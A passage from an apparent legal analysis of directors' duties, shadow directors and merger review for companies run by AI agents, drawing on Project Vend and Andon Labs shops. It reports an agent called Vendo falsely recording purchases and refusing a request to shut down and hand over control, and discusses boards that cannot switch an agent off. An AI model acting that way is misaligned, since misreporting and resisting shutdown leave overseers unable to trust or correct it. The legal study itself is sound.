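Keeping AI systems off the board may have the side effect that a company does not count as knowing what its software has detected. German and Swiss courts have traditionally treated a company as knowing only what the members of its governing bodies know. Suppose a company's contract software detects that the seller of a car does not own it, but the director who signs the contract is unaware of this. On the traditional view, the company bought in good faith and could become the car's owner. Jung favours a newer approach, under which the company also counts as knowing what its software should have reported to the director or what the director should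 have looked up.

Daeenabi argues in the *Hastings Law Journal* that American corporations should be free to appoint AI directors alongside humans and companies. Daeenabi reasons that AI directors can offer benefits humans cannot, that the usual justifications for requiring directors to be natural persons fail, and that the change would suit American ideals such as freedom of contract. Daeenabi considers the legal change simple, but deleting the word "natural" from Delaware's statute would only allow companies to be directors. An AI agent would still not be a "person" unless the legislature said so.

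Freedom of contract is a good reason to let shareholders risk their own money, but it does little to justify imposing those risks on people who never agreed to them, such as someone the company injures. These people are the most likely to need a director they can sue.

The Oxford post makes a more modest proposal, which its author developed with Todd Henderson of the University of Chicago. Professional firms, which they call board service providers, would serve as directors or even replace the whole board. This largely answers the worry about compensation, because a firm can have assets and insurance. An AI agent might do much of the firm's work. Lawmakers who allowed such firms would have to decide whether to require them to have human directors. Without that requirement, the proposal would also permit boards with no humans behind them.

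### Applying the rules to Company A and Company B

Company B could not meet the rules for a corporation in any country in the table. If it were an ordinary British company, the government could order it to appoint a human director and prosecute it for refusing. The act also makes officers liable for a refusal, but Company B has no officers, so it would pay any fine from its own assets.

Company B is a Delaware LLC, so it breaks no rule by having no human manager, but on the literal reading it has no manager at all. In the test purchase, the seller's lawyers would ask who has authority to sign for the buyer. If Company B could name only the AI agent, the seller would risk signing a $200 million contract and having a court later hold that nobody had the power to sign for the buyer. A careful seller would insist on a signatory whose authority did not depend on Bayern's argument, and Company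 B has no members who could appoint one.

Company A passes this check because Delaware requires only one director, and the company's director is human. (A British public company would need two.) If the purchase ruined the company, its creditors would know whom to question, and a court could decide whether she had failed in her duties. But the eligibility rules don't cover how a director makes decisions, so a registrar who learned that she had approved the $200 million offer without reading it would have no grounds under these rules for treating her seat as vacant.

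## Judging whether the directors still direct the company

The law on directors' duties governs how directors do their job. Courts usually apply it after the company has lost money or broken the law and somebody wants the directors to pay. Judges developed these duties with human colleagues and advisers in mind, so nobody can be sure how courts would treat a board that follows an AI agent.

### Care, loyalty and independent judgment

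Directors of a Delaware corporation owe it a duty of care, which means informing themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which means acting in good faith for the company's benefit instead of their own. If they meet both duties, courts defer to their decisions under the business judgment rule. Allen (1996) explained in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, a ruling of Delaware's Court of Chancery, that even a decision a judge considers "stupid" or "egregious" brings no liability if the directors reached it by a rational process or in a good-faith effort to help the company.

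The rule protects a board that uses an AI agent carefully. If the directors read the agent's case for buying a factory, question its assumptions and then accept it, they are protected even if the factory fails. A director who approves proposals without reading them is in a weaker position, because a court will find little sign of a decision-making process.

British law is more explicit. Section 173 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires a director to "exercise independent judgment". Section 174 requires the care, skill and diligence of a reasonably diligent person in the same role, and sets a higher standard for a director with special knowledge. A court could therefore expect a former software engineer to supervise an AI agent more closely than a director with no technical background.

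Under two exceptions in section 173, directors may follow an agreement, duly made by the company, that restricts their future discretion, and they may act in a way that the company's constitution authorises. A constitution that requires the directors to follow an AI agent arguably meets the second exception. The duty of care would still apply, so the directors would have to consider in each important case whether following the agent was sensible.

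### The duty to keep watch

Caremark was a health care company with about 7,000 employees. It paid doctors for consulting and research, and some of those doctors prescribed its products to patients whose treatment the government paid for. Federal law forbids payments for such referrals. Prosecutors alleged that one doctor had received more than $1.1 million for distributing a growth hormone. The company pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid a total of about $250 million. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to supervise the staff.

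Allen approved a settlement that cost the directors nothing, because the evidence against them was weak. They had taken legal advice, commissioned audits and approved an ethics manual. But he wrote that directors must try in good faith, even before anything makes them suspicious, to ensure that the company has a system that gives them timely information about its performance and its compliance with the law.

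In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), the Delaware Supreme Court applied this duty to Blue Bell, an ice cream maker. In 2015 its products caused an outbreak of listeria, a dangerous bacterium, that killed three people. Blue Bell recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workers. According to the shareholder who sued, managers had received ten positive listeria tests in 2014, but the board heard about none of them. The board also had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety at its meetings and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Without deciding whether these allegations were true, the court held that they supported an inference of bad faith, which breaches the duty of loyalty, and let the case go ahead.

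According to the law firm Skadden (2019), directors are liable if they utterly failed to set up any reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it. Company A's director fits the second description better. Her agent may send her a report every day, and she knows she doesn't read them. If one report mentioned contaminated ice cream, she would have ignored information that Blue Bell's directors allegedly never received.

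*A Director's Duty of Oversight after Marchand in "Caremark" Case* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2022) advises boards to design their monitoring around the company's particular risks. At a company where an AI agent makes the decisions, the agent's conduct is surely one of those risks. A board that received excellent food safety reports but had no way to learn what the agent was doing would be leaving an important risk unmonitored.

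Shareholders rarely win these cases. Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) calls the hurdle they face "daunting". A Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance commentary on a ruling in favour of Boeing's directors recommends that boards record how they investigate problems and follow them up, at the time they do so. That is good advice for an honest board, but such records are now weaker evidence that a board is attentive, because an AI agent can produce flawless minutes and follow-up memos for directors who have read none of them.

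### How much a board can hand over

The Delaware Code requires management "by or under the direction of" the board, so directors need not make every decision themselves. Allen observed that most decisions never reach them, but that the board itself must authorise some, including mergers, changes in capital structure, fundamental changes in the business, and the chief executive's appointment and pay. A board can probably let an AI agent set prices and order stock, much as it would a sales manager, provided it monitors the agent. It should not let the agent decide on something like the test purchase, which would fundamentally change the business.

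A board can also pass many of its powers to a committee, but only directors may sit on one, which excludes an AI agent.

Directors may act without a meeting if they all consent in writing or electronically, and the company must file their consents with its minutes. The Delaware Code also lets a director give consent in advance, to take effect up to 60 days later. The better reading is that this doesn't permit a blanket consent to whatever an agent proposes over the next two months, though somebody could argue otherwise. The provision covers consent to an "action", and a director who doesn't yet know what the action is cannot have considered it.

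### Whether software counts as an expert

Directors often have to rely on people who know more than they do. The Delaware Code "fully" protects a director who relies in good faith on the company's records, or on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. The protection extends to "any other person", on three conditions:

- The director reasonably believes that the matter is within that person's professional or expert competence.
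- Somebody selected the person with reasonable care on the company's behalf.
- The director relies on the person in good faith.

Uebler (2010) gives lawyers, economists, investment bankers and professors as examples of the experts directors need, and notes that valuing a company is particularly subjective. An AI system might value a company better than any of them, but it is not a legal person, so on a literal reading it cannot be an "other person". A court could read the term more broadly, since the rule is meant to let directors use knowledge they lack. But part of the reason for trusting bankers is that they risk their reputation, and perhaps a lawsuit, if they are careless, and an AI system does not face those risks.

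A careful board can avoid the problem. If an employee checks the system's valuation and presents it, the directors are relying on the employee. If an outside firm runs the system and puts its name to the report, they are relying on the firm, which is a legal person. The reference to company records is less helpful, because it clearly covers a sales ledger that software keeps, but a recommendation to spend $200 million is not a record in the same sense.

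This protection would not help Company A's director, even if a court accepted software as an expert. It covers reliance on information and opinions, and she can hardly claim to have relied on a report she never opened. Losing the protection does not make her liable, but she would have to defend her conduct without it.

### Shadow directors

British law also covers people who run a company without a seat on its board. According to the official notes to the *Companies Act 2006*, the word "director" should apply to anyone who exercises real power within the company. A de facto director acts as a director without a valid appointment. Someone who stays in the background may be a shadow director. Witney's study of the duties such people owe traces the term to a definition in a 1917 statute.

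The current test is in the part of the act headed *A company's directors*. A shadow director is a person whose directions or instructions the directors are "accustomed" to follow. Here is how it applies to Karl, the banned fraudster who controls a haulage company through Ana, and to three candidates at a company whose board always does what an AI agent proposes:

| Part of the test | Karl | The AI agent | The developer of the AI model | A firm that runs the agent for the company |
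|---|---|---|---|---|
| A "person" | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gives directions or instructions | Yes | In effect, yes | Probably not to this company | Arguably, if it sets the agent's goals or changes its decisions |
| The directors are accustomed to follow them | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if the agent passes them on |
| Gives only professional advice | No | No, if it decides everything | Does not arise | Possibly |

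"Accustomed" implies a habit, so obeying somebody once is not enough. Professional advice is exempt, so a solicitor does not become a shadow director merely because the board always takes the solicitor's advice. Other exceptions cover ministers' advice and people exercising powers under a statute. An AI agent that chooses the company's prices, staff and acquisitions does far more than advise, so its behaviour fits the test well, and it falls outside the definition only because it is not a person.

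The developer is an unlikely substitute. Burri suggested that if managers became complacent, programmers might be the only people with real influence over a company, and noted that company law has few or no rules about them. That worry is reasonable for a program written for one firm, but a laboratory that sells the same model to thousands of businesses knows nothing about most of them and can hardly be instructing their boards.

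The case against an operator is stronger, especially if the operator writes the agent's goals and can overrule the agent. The operator would probably reply that it provides a professional service. If the operator is also the company's parent, a further exception means it does not owe a director's general duties merely because the subsidiary's board does what the parent wants.

A shadow director owes the same general duties as other directors, so far as they can apply. Witney cites the Insolvency Act among the statutes that extend liability to shadow directors. Karl's ban would not excuse him, because the *Companies Act 2006* preserves the liability of a banned person who acts as a shadow director. When an AI agent gives the orders and no operator meets the test for a shadow director, only the appointed directors can be held responsible. A director who always obeys has probably breached section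 173 herself, which narrows the gap in liability.

### Who has a reason to sue

In Britain, directors owe their general duties to the company, so the company normally has to bring the claim. Delaware directors owe theirs to the corporation and its stockholders. A shareholder can sometimes sue on the company's behalf in a derivative suit, as a Blue Bell shareholder did.

Nobody at Company A has any reason to do this. If the agent wastes $5 million, the loss falls on the only shareholder, who is also the director at fault, so she would have to sue herself. Suppliers and employees can claim what the company owes them, but they cannot enforce her duties to it.

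Insolvency changes this, because an outsider then takes over the company's claims and pursues them for the creditors. British law also requires directors to consider creditors' interests in some circumstances. A regulator might step in before insolvency if the company had broken the law.

Many Delaware corporations have a charter clause that limits directors' liability for damages, but not for bad faith, as Potter Anderson's *The Omnipresent Specter of the Duty of Good Faith* explains. If Company A has such a clause, its creditors would need to prove more than carelessness. They could argue that a director who knowingly reads nothing has abandoned her job, much as Blue Bell's board allegedly made no effort to monitor food safety. She might reply that the agent had a better record than she did and that she honestly thought the company was safer under its control. Her reply would be more convincing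 if the agent had only overpaid for a competitor than if it had broken safety law and told her so in a report she didn't read.

A listed company is different because outside shareholders bear most of the losses from the board's neglect. They can vote the directors out, sell their shares or bring a derivative suit, though such a suit is still difficult. To pursue claims against two executives, Blue Bell's shareholder had to cast doubt on whether a majority of the board could decide impartially whether to sue them. That required eight compromised directors, and the lower court counted seven. Strine counted an eighth, a former finance chief who allegedly owed his whole career to the chief executive's family.

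Directors' duties are therefore weakest in companies with one owner, which are also the easiest to hand over to an AI agent.

### What AI-run businesses have done so far

Two experiments show how much of a small business an AI agent can already run, and which decisions the business's owners prefer to make themselves. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents by having them run real businesses, took part in both.

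Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the earlier business began as a single small shop in the company's office, with one of its Claude models as shopkeeper. The shop lost money. In the second phase, described in *Project Vend* (2025), the shopkeeper had newer models and better tools, and answered to a second AI agent with the title of chief executive. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

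The AI chief executive was a poor supervisor. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent after it arrived, but it tripled the number of refunds and approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable in spite of its chief executive, and points out that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. A board that relies on a second copy of an AI agent to check the first should expect the same problem. A rule that made the shopkeeper research prices and delivery times before quoting them was more useful.

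Humans kept control of the money, because the shopkeeper had no access to a payment system and had to ask a human before buying anything. People also had to step in several times when it made mistakes. Both agents were ready to agree a fixed price for onions to be delivered months later, until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. The shopkeeper offered somebody a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. After a muddled vote on the chief executive's name, it announced that a member of staff had become the actual chief executive.

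Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, in April 2026. It gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) described Luna as in effect the chief executive, choosing the goods and setting their prices. The agent also hired two full-time workers. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reported that visitors found no price tags and far too many candles, and KTVU mentioned mistakes in staff schedules. The shop was still open in November, according to Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026).

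Accounts of who decides at the shop conflict. Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, says that its businesses have no human decision-makers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). But in Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, the agent said that Andon Labs staff handle some financial approvals and sign off on major decisions, such as changing the opening hours or making a large investment. *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post by Luna, adds that the agent approved orders of tinned seafood and greeting cards, deals with artists, and changes to staff schedules without asking anyone. An AI agent's description of its own powers is weak evidence (in the Sherwood News interview, it called itself the shop's owner but also said that Andon Labs owns the shop). Still, the division of decisions it describes is plausible, and close to the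 one that Allen drew between ordinary decisions and those for the board.

Andon Labs also kept the workers on its own payroll, with guaranteed wages, so that nobody's livelihood would depend on an AI system's judgment alone. But its profile at the investor Y Combinator, *Andon Labs*, calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage" and says the company aims to build organisations without them.

The company's other agents have had mixed results. One that runs a café in Stockholm ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, according to *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), though the café passed a labour inspection. Another, Vendo, lost track of several orders while buying supplies for a *Fortune* conference and recorded items as bought when they weren't. Allen accepted that directors may assume their employees are honest unless they have grounds for suspicion. Vendo's false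 records may have been simple errors, but they are a good reason not to extend the same trust to an AI agent's reports.

A member of *Fortune*'s staff also asked Vendo to shut itself down and hand control to a human, and it refused. The refusal is less alarming than it sounds, because an agent that shut down whenever a customer asked would be useless, and Vendo had also rejected a forged letter that claimed official approval. The refusal would have been much more serious if the request had come from someone with authority over Vendo.

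These businesses are small, their owners were watching closely, and none of them tested a board of directors. The agents in Project Vend ran on models from 2025, and today's would probably make fewer mistakes. But better agents may also make directors more complacent. Petersson said the original vending machine was doing so well within six months that it had become "a bit boring".

### Signs that a board no longer decides

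An investigator, a lender or a worried shareholder could look for the following signs. Some come from court rulings or commentary on them. The others are inferences, and no court has adopted them as a test for AI-directed companies.

| Sign | Basis |
|---|---|
| The board receives no regular reports on the company's main risks | Source: the allegations in Strine |
| No records show directors investigating problems or following them up | Source: Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, on the Boeing ruling |
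| The agent settles matters that the board must authorise itself, such as a merger | Source: the list in Allen |
| The agent can spend large sums without asking a human | Inference from the controls that Anthropic kept |
| Directors almost never reject or change a proposal | Inference; Anthropic measured this for an AI supervisor, not a human board |
| Directors approve documents faster than anyone could read them | Inference |
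| Directors cannot explain a major decision in their own words | Inference |
| Everything the board knows about the agent comes from the agent | Inference from the false notes that Lichtenberg reported |
| Nobody could switch the agent off and keep the business running | Inference, partly from Vendo's refusal |

Approval times are the easiest of these to measure. A 90-page purchase agreement takes about three hours to read at two minutes a page, so a director who approved it 40 seconds after receiving it did not read it first. But she might have read an earlier draft, so an investigator should ask what she saw before that day.

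A low rejection rate is weaker evidence. The AI chief executive in Project Vend approved about 89 per cent of the requests for leniency, but a good human board may approve even more of what its managers propose, because the managers drop weak ideas beforehand. Observers can learn more from whether the directors ever ask questions, demand changes or delay a decision. A company could also test its board by giving it a plainly bad proposal, such as the onion contract, and seeing whether anybody stops it.

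Company A's director has the legal right to switch the agent off. But if only the agent has the details of the company's suppliers, its promises to customers and its loan repayment dates, doing so could close the business within days. An investigator should ask whether the company has ever run without the agent, even for a day, and who else has the passwords.

### The test purchase

Company A shows several of these signs, and its director has probably breached her duty of care by approving a $200 million offer without reading it. In Britain she would also have breached the duty of independent judgment. But these breaches would be unlikely to stop the purchase. No official checks in advance how a director reached her decision, and the only shareholder has no complaint. The seller has the signature of a properly appointed director and wants the money. The lender's questions are still the most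 likely obstacle. If the company later collapsed, its creditors might recover something from her, but probably only a small part of the $200 million.

Company B has no directors to hold to these duties. The British test for shadow directors would not help, since it applies only to someone who instructs a company's directors. If a firm operates the agent, a British court might treat that firm as a de facto director instead, but only if the firm itself was making the decisions.

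## Reviewing an acquisition for its effect on competition

Merger review is the first check that lets a public official stop the test purchase before it completes. In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976 requires the parties to larger deals to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then wait 30 days for most deals or 15 for cash tender offers, as the FTC explained in the Federal Register (2023). The European Commission reviews the largest deals in the EU, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviews deals in Britain.

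An official has to determine whether an acquisition changes who controls a business, whether it is large enough to review, who the buyer is, whether it would harm competition, and what to do if it would.

### Three definitions of control

Buying all of a company's shares, as in the test purchase, gives the buyer control under any definition. The definitions differ on smaller stakes and on control without shares, the only kind an AI system could have.

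The EU's Merger Regulation defines control as the possibility of exercising "decisive influence" over a business through rights, contracts or any other means. British authorities can review an acquisition that gives only "material influence" over a company's policy. Miller and Raven, two antitrust lawyers, describe this as a lower standard for minority shareholdings. The difference affected the airline Ryanair, which owned just under 30 per cent of its rival Aer Lingus. The European Commission blocked a full takeover in 2007 but could not make Ryanair sell the shares it already had, because they did not give it control. The British authorities later ordered Ryanair to cut its stake to 5 per cent.

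The American definition of control relies mostly on numerical thresholds. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *16 C.F.R. § 801.1 Definitions*, whoever holds at least half of a corporation's voting shares, or has a contractual power to choose at least half of its directors, controls it. Whoever has a right to at least half of an LLC's profits, or to at least half of its assets if it dissolves, controls the LLC. According to the International Competition Network (2018), an association of competition authorities, a change of control often doesn't affect whether the parties must report a share purchase. The definition serves mainly to identify the buyer and its size.

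| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Half the votes or half the board seats; for an LLC, half the profits or assets | Decisive influence, by any means | Material influence, control in fact or a controlling interest |
| Notification | Compulsory above the thresholds | Compulsory above the thresholds | Voluntary |
| Legal test | The deal may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly | The deal would significantly impede effective competition | The deal may cause a substantial lessening of competition |
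| Who can block a deal | A federal court | The European Commission | The CMA |

An AI agent that sets Company A's prices and chooses its acquisitions has, in substance, the power that the European and British tests describe. But the EU regulation refers to control by "persons" or "undertakings". EU courts define an undertaking as any entity engaged in economic activity, regardless of its legal status, so one could argue that an AI agent trading on its own account is one. The argument is weak for an agent inside a company, because the agent's trading is the company's trading, and an authority would treat the two as a single business. Company A also does not take part in a merger when its director stops reading the agent's proposals, because no other business has gained power over it.

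### How the CMA assessed Microsoft's influence over OpenAI

Competition authorities have experience looking for control that share registers don't record. In *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had to decide whether Microsoft had come to control OpenAI. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion, but it had no right to appoint a director, and its votes gave it little more than an investor's usual protections.

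British law recognises three levels of control over a company, and a move from a lower level to a higher one can count as a new merger. The lowest is material influence, which lets one company affect another's policy (its strategy and behaviour in the market), for example by vetoing proposals. The next is de facto control, which lets it determine that policy. The highest is a controlling interest. The CMA accepted that there is no "bright line" between the first two and looked at how the partnership worked in practice.

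It examined three sources of influence. The first was money. Internal documents showed that Microsoft used its position as the largest funder to exert considerable influence over OpenAI's commercial policy. The second was computing power, which OpenAI needed to train and sell its models and for years had to buy exclusively from Microsoft. The third was Microsoft's exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology, along with contract terms that restricted how OpenAI could sell it.

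The CMA had opened the case in December 2023, shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him days later. Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and his staff. The CMA thought Altman might not have returned without this support, but it called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver". Microsoft had less than an hour's notice of the dismissal, and most of OpenAI's staff had threatened to resign unless the board reversed it.

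By early 2025 OpenAI had found new investors, enlarged its board and could buy some computing power from companies other than Microsoft. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but could not determine its policy. Microsoft had acquired material influence in 2019, and the deadline for reviewing that change had long passed. The CMA therefore had no jurisdiction and did not decide whether the partnership harmed competition.

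In AI cases, the CMA considers whether an arrangement makes one firm so dependent on another that the other can influence or control its commercial policy. Company A depends almost entirely on its AI agent. If an outside firm runs the agent and writes its goals, the CMA could find that this firm has material influence over Company A, or even control, without owning any shares. If the director licenses a standard model and writes the instructions herself, no outside firm has that role. Company B's supplier of computing power might also have material influence over it, at least if Company B could not easily switch suppliers.

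Timing would also be a problem. Once a merger has taken place and the main facts are known, the CMA has four months to refer it for an in-depth investigation. If a board relies a little more each month on an operator's agent, there is no obvious date from which to count the four months. The CMA's case took 15 months, and the partnership kept changing during that time.

### Whether the test purchase is large enough to notify

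The American thresholds rise or fall each year. For 2026, Morrison Foerster's *FTC Announces Updated HSR Filing Thresholds for 2026* (2026) gives these:

- If the deal is worth $133.9 million or less, the parties do not have to file.
- Between $133.9 million and $535.5 million, they must file if one side has yearly sales or total assets of at least $267.8 million and the other has at least $26.8 million.
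- Above $535.5 million, they must file whatever their size, unless an exemption applies.

The $200 million test purchase falls in the middle band, so the size of the parties matters. The competitor's sales of $300 million exceed the larger figure, and Company A's $40 million exceeds the smaller one, so the parties must report the deal and wait before closing.

Company A and its competitor would not have to notify the European Commission, because their combined sales of $340 million are far too low for either EU test. The main test requires combined worldwide sales of more than €5 billion, with at least two of the companies each selling more than €250 million in the EU. An alternative test lowers the combined figure to €2.5 billion but adds conditions about sales in individual countries. Member states have their own, lower thresholds.

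In Britain, the turnover test counts only the sales of the target, here the competitor. Since January 2025, the CMA can review a deal if the target's UK sales exceed £100 million, which would be more than a third of the competitor's worldwide sales. Otherwise, the CMA would need to show that the two companies together supply at least a quarter of some product or service in the UK and that the deal increases that share. A further test requires the buyer or target to have UK sales above £350 million, and these companies are too small to meet it. If the competitor sells mainly to Americans, the CMA probably has no jurisdiction. Even if it does, the parties may choose not to notify it of the deal, but they then risk an investigation after completion.

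### The ultimate parent entity

American officials measure the size of each side at the level of its "ultimate parent entity", which the rules define as an entity that no other entity controls. To find it, an examiner starts with the company making the purchase, identifies who controls it, then who controls that entity, and so on until there is no further controller. All the businesses below the ultimate parent count as one buyer.

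Company A's ultimate parent is its shareholder, because she holds all the votes and the rules treat a natural person as an entity. This is true no matter how little she reads. If she also owned a second company with $500 million in sales, officials would add those sales to Company A's and would want to know whether the second company competed with the target.

The rules also cover ordinary nominees. To "hold" shares means to be their beneficial owner, directly or through agents and others, so a stockbroker that keeps shares in its own name for a client does not hold them. If Ana's shares in the haulage company really belong to Karl, then Karl is the ultimate parent, and his other haulage firm is part of the same buyer. The authority can apply this rule only if it learns about Karl. An AI agent cannot be the ultimate parent, because the list of entities includes natural persons, companies,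 trusts, foundations and clubs, but has no category that covers software.

Often nobody holds half of anything. An FTC staff interpretation deals with an LLC in which two brothers would each own 49 per cent of the voting interests and their children 1 per cent each. Neither brother controlled the LLC, so it was its own ultimate parent. The same is true of any listed company without a dominant shareholder. (Two shareholders with exactly 50 per cent each are both ultimate parents.)

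Running an LLC does not amount to controlling it under these rules. In a letter that staff at the FTC (1999) approved, a lawyer recorded their view that the only relevant factors were rights to half of the profits or half of the assets on dissolution. A later enquiry to the FTC (2007) gives a striking example. A corporation, X, planned to put $49 million into a new LLC and manage it, while more than 50 other investors contributed $2 million in total. The LLC would borrow another $74 million and spend the whole $125 million on an acquisition. If it dissolved, X would get its $49 million back first and then a tenth of the remaining $76 million:

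(49 + 0.10 × 76) / 125 = 56.6 / 125 = 45.28 per cent.

That is less than half, so the FTC official who replied agreed that X did not control the LLC, although X supplied 96 per cent of the investors' money and made the decisions. The calculation could be challenged because it ignores the loan. If the LLC first repaid the $74 million, only $51 million would remain, and X would receive $49.2 million of it, or about 96 per cent. Staff interpretations are informal and do not bind the FTC, so another official might have insisted on deducting the loan first.

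### Company B as the buyer

Company B has no members, so nobody has a right to half of its profits or assets, and it is its own ultimate parent. Having no human owner left the beneficial-ownership forms blank, but it causes no difficulty in the acquisition review, where the rules treat Company B like a listed company with thousands of small shareholders.

Whether Company B must notify officials of the $200 million purchase depends on its accounts. The practitioners' guide *Mergers and Acquisitions* explains that officials take sales from a company's annual income statement and assets from its last regular balance sheet. If Company B has sales of $40 million, like Company A, it must file. If it sells only $5 million a year but its last balance sheet included the $200 million in cash, it must also file, because its assets exceed $26.8 million.

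If a newly formed company has no balance sheet yet, its assets exclude the cash it will spend on the acquisition. The LLC in the 2007 enquiry therefore had a size of zero and did not have to file, and neither would a new Company B with nothing but the purchase money. The exclusion makes sense for a genuinely new business, which adds nothing to the competitor's market power, but it also means that the agencies might not learn of the deal. They could still investigate and challenge it, because the ban on anticompetitive mergers applies to deals of any size.

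Section 801.90 of the HSR rules also requires officials to disregard any transaction or "other device" used for the purpose of avoiding the duty to file, and to apply the rules to the substance of the deal. If a large competitor had set up Company B, funded it and arranged to take over the target later, the agencies could treat the competitor as the real buyer. The provision is harder to apply if an AI agent designed the structure, because somebody must have had the purpose of avoiding a filing. An investigator could look for that purpose in the agent's instructions or recorded reasoning, and could argue that a company has whatever purpose its decision-maker pursued. No court appears to have ruled on that argument.

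If Company B does have to file, it may be unable to. The rules require an officer or director to certify that the notification is true and complete or, if the business has neither, an individual who performs similar functions. On a literal reading, Company B has nobody who qualifies. Without a valid certificate, the waiting period does not start and Company B cannot lawfully complete the purchase. This requirement is a stronger barrier to Company B than anything in the definition of control, though one human officer with authority to sign would satisfy it.

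### The form in force after the 2026 court ruling

The FTC introduced a much longer notification form in February 2025. A federal judge in Texas struck it down on 12 February 2026, finding that the FTC had not shown that the form's benefits reasonably outweighed its "significant and widespread costs" (Mondaq's *Merger Filing Update*). On 19 March an appeals court refused to keep the form in place during the FTC's appeal, so the earlier form is in force again (Cleary Gottlieb's *The Old HSR Form is Back (For Now)*, 2026). The FTC said it would still accept the longer form from parties who chose to use it (Greenberg Traurig's *Denying FTC Request, Fifth Circuit Ends Stay*).

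The form in force requires the buyer to name holders of at least 5 per cent but less than half of the ultimate parent and of the company making the purchase. It does not require a list of the buyer's officers and directors. The longer form also required the buyer to name such holders in every company between those two, according to the National Law Review, and to give information about its directors and officers who also served at other firms in the target's industry. Company A's answers would be nearly the same on either form, because it has no minority holders, its director sits on no other board, and neither form has a question about who or what makes the buyer's decisions.

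Officials are more likely to discover the AI agent from the documents that accompany the form. A buyer must submit any studies and reports prepared "by or for" an officer or director that analyse the deal's effect on markets or competitors. The agent's 60-page case for buying the competitor would qualify, because the agent prepared it for Company A's director. An analysis the agent wrote only for its own use might not. Company B has no officers or directors, so the parties could argue that the requirement covers none of the agent's papers. If that argument succeeded, the agencies would have to ask separately for their best early evidence of a buyer's intentions.

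### Why a buyer run by an AI agent would normally pass

The legal test in all three systems concerns harm to competition. When a merger leaves customers with too few alternatives, a price increase hurts them in the same way whether a person or a program decides on it. Lawmakers address worries about the buyer's character in other laws, such as those on national security and bank ownership.

Suppose that Company A and its competitor sell in a market worth $2 billion a year. Company A has 2 per cent of it and the competitor 15 per cent. Officials often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the firms' percentage shares. When firms with shares *a* and *b* merge, the index rises by

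(*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*² = 2*ab*,

which is 2 × 2 × 15 = 60 points here. Guidelines that the American agencies issued in 2023 presume harm if the index rises by more than 100 points and either the merged firm has more than 30 per cent of the market or the index ends above 1,800. The test purchase would not trigger that presumption, and unless officials found some special reason for concern, they would let the waiting period expire.

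If the same agent were running the same company but the whole market were worth only $800 million, the shares would be 5 and 37.5 per cent. The merged firm would have 42.5 per cent, the index would rise by 375 points, and the agencies would probably investigate.

Human buyers usually get clearance too. *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260* (Robinson, 2026) reports a preliminary count of about 2,555 deals notified in the year to September 2026. Only a small share of deals end in litigation.

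An AI's direction of the buyer could still matter as evidence. Economists who predict the effects of a merger generally assume that the merged firm will try to maximise profits. An agent instructed to put market share ahead of profit might charge less than they expect for several years, then more once its rivals had closed. An authority that doubted the assumption could ask for the agent's instructions, which might show the buyer's plans more plainly than the minutes of a human board.

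Competition officials do judge the buyer itself in one situation. If they allow a merger on condition that the parties sell a factory or a brand, they normally decide whether to approve the buyer, which must be independent of the seller and able to run the business as a serious competitor. If Company A offered to buy the factory, officials would have good reason to find out who would manage it.

### What an authority can order

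If the first documents raise concerns, the American agencies can issue a "second request" for much more information, which extends the waiting period. They cannot block a deal themselves and have to persuade a court to do it. The FTC now brings its merger challenges only in federal court, according to Law360's *FTC's Ferguson*. On 2 December 2026, the FTC and several states sued to stop Cintas, a uniform supplier, from buying its rival UniFirst for $5.5 billion, as Robinson reports. The European Commission and the CMA can prohibit a merger themselves, though the companies can then challenge the decision in court.

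Authorities may instead accept a remedy. Selling part of the business is usually more reliable than a promise about future conduct, such as continuing to supply a rival on fair terms, because a sale needs little supervision afterwards, while a promise depends on somebody keeping it. Company A's director could answer to a court if the agent broke the promise, but Company B would have only its own assets to back a promise, so an authority would be wise to insist on a sale in its case.

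The maximum penalty for failing to file is $53,088 a day, or about $19.4 million for a full year, according to Mayer Brown's *FTC Ups HSR Act Thresholds in 2026 Annual Update*. The HSR Act imposes it on the "person" who fails to comply, and on that person's officers and directors. Since Company A's shareholder is its ultimate parent, she could owe the penalty herself, despite the limited liability that normally protects an owner. At Company B, only the company could owe it.

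An incomplete filing can bring as large a penalty as a missing one. In August 2026 the private equity firm KKR agreed to pay $250 million, more than 20 times any earlier HSR penalty. The Justice Department had alleged that KKR altered documents in its filings for eight deals, omitted required documents from those for ten and failed to file for two, according to Cooley's *DOJ Announces ‘Historic’ $250 Million Penalty for HSR Filing Violations* (2026). Company A's director runs a similar risk because her agent would probably assemble the notification. If it left out an awkward report, she would have certified an incomplete filing as complete without checking it.

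### One AI system running several rivals

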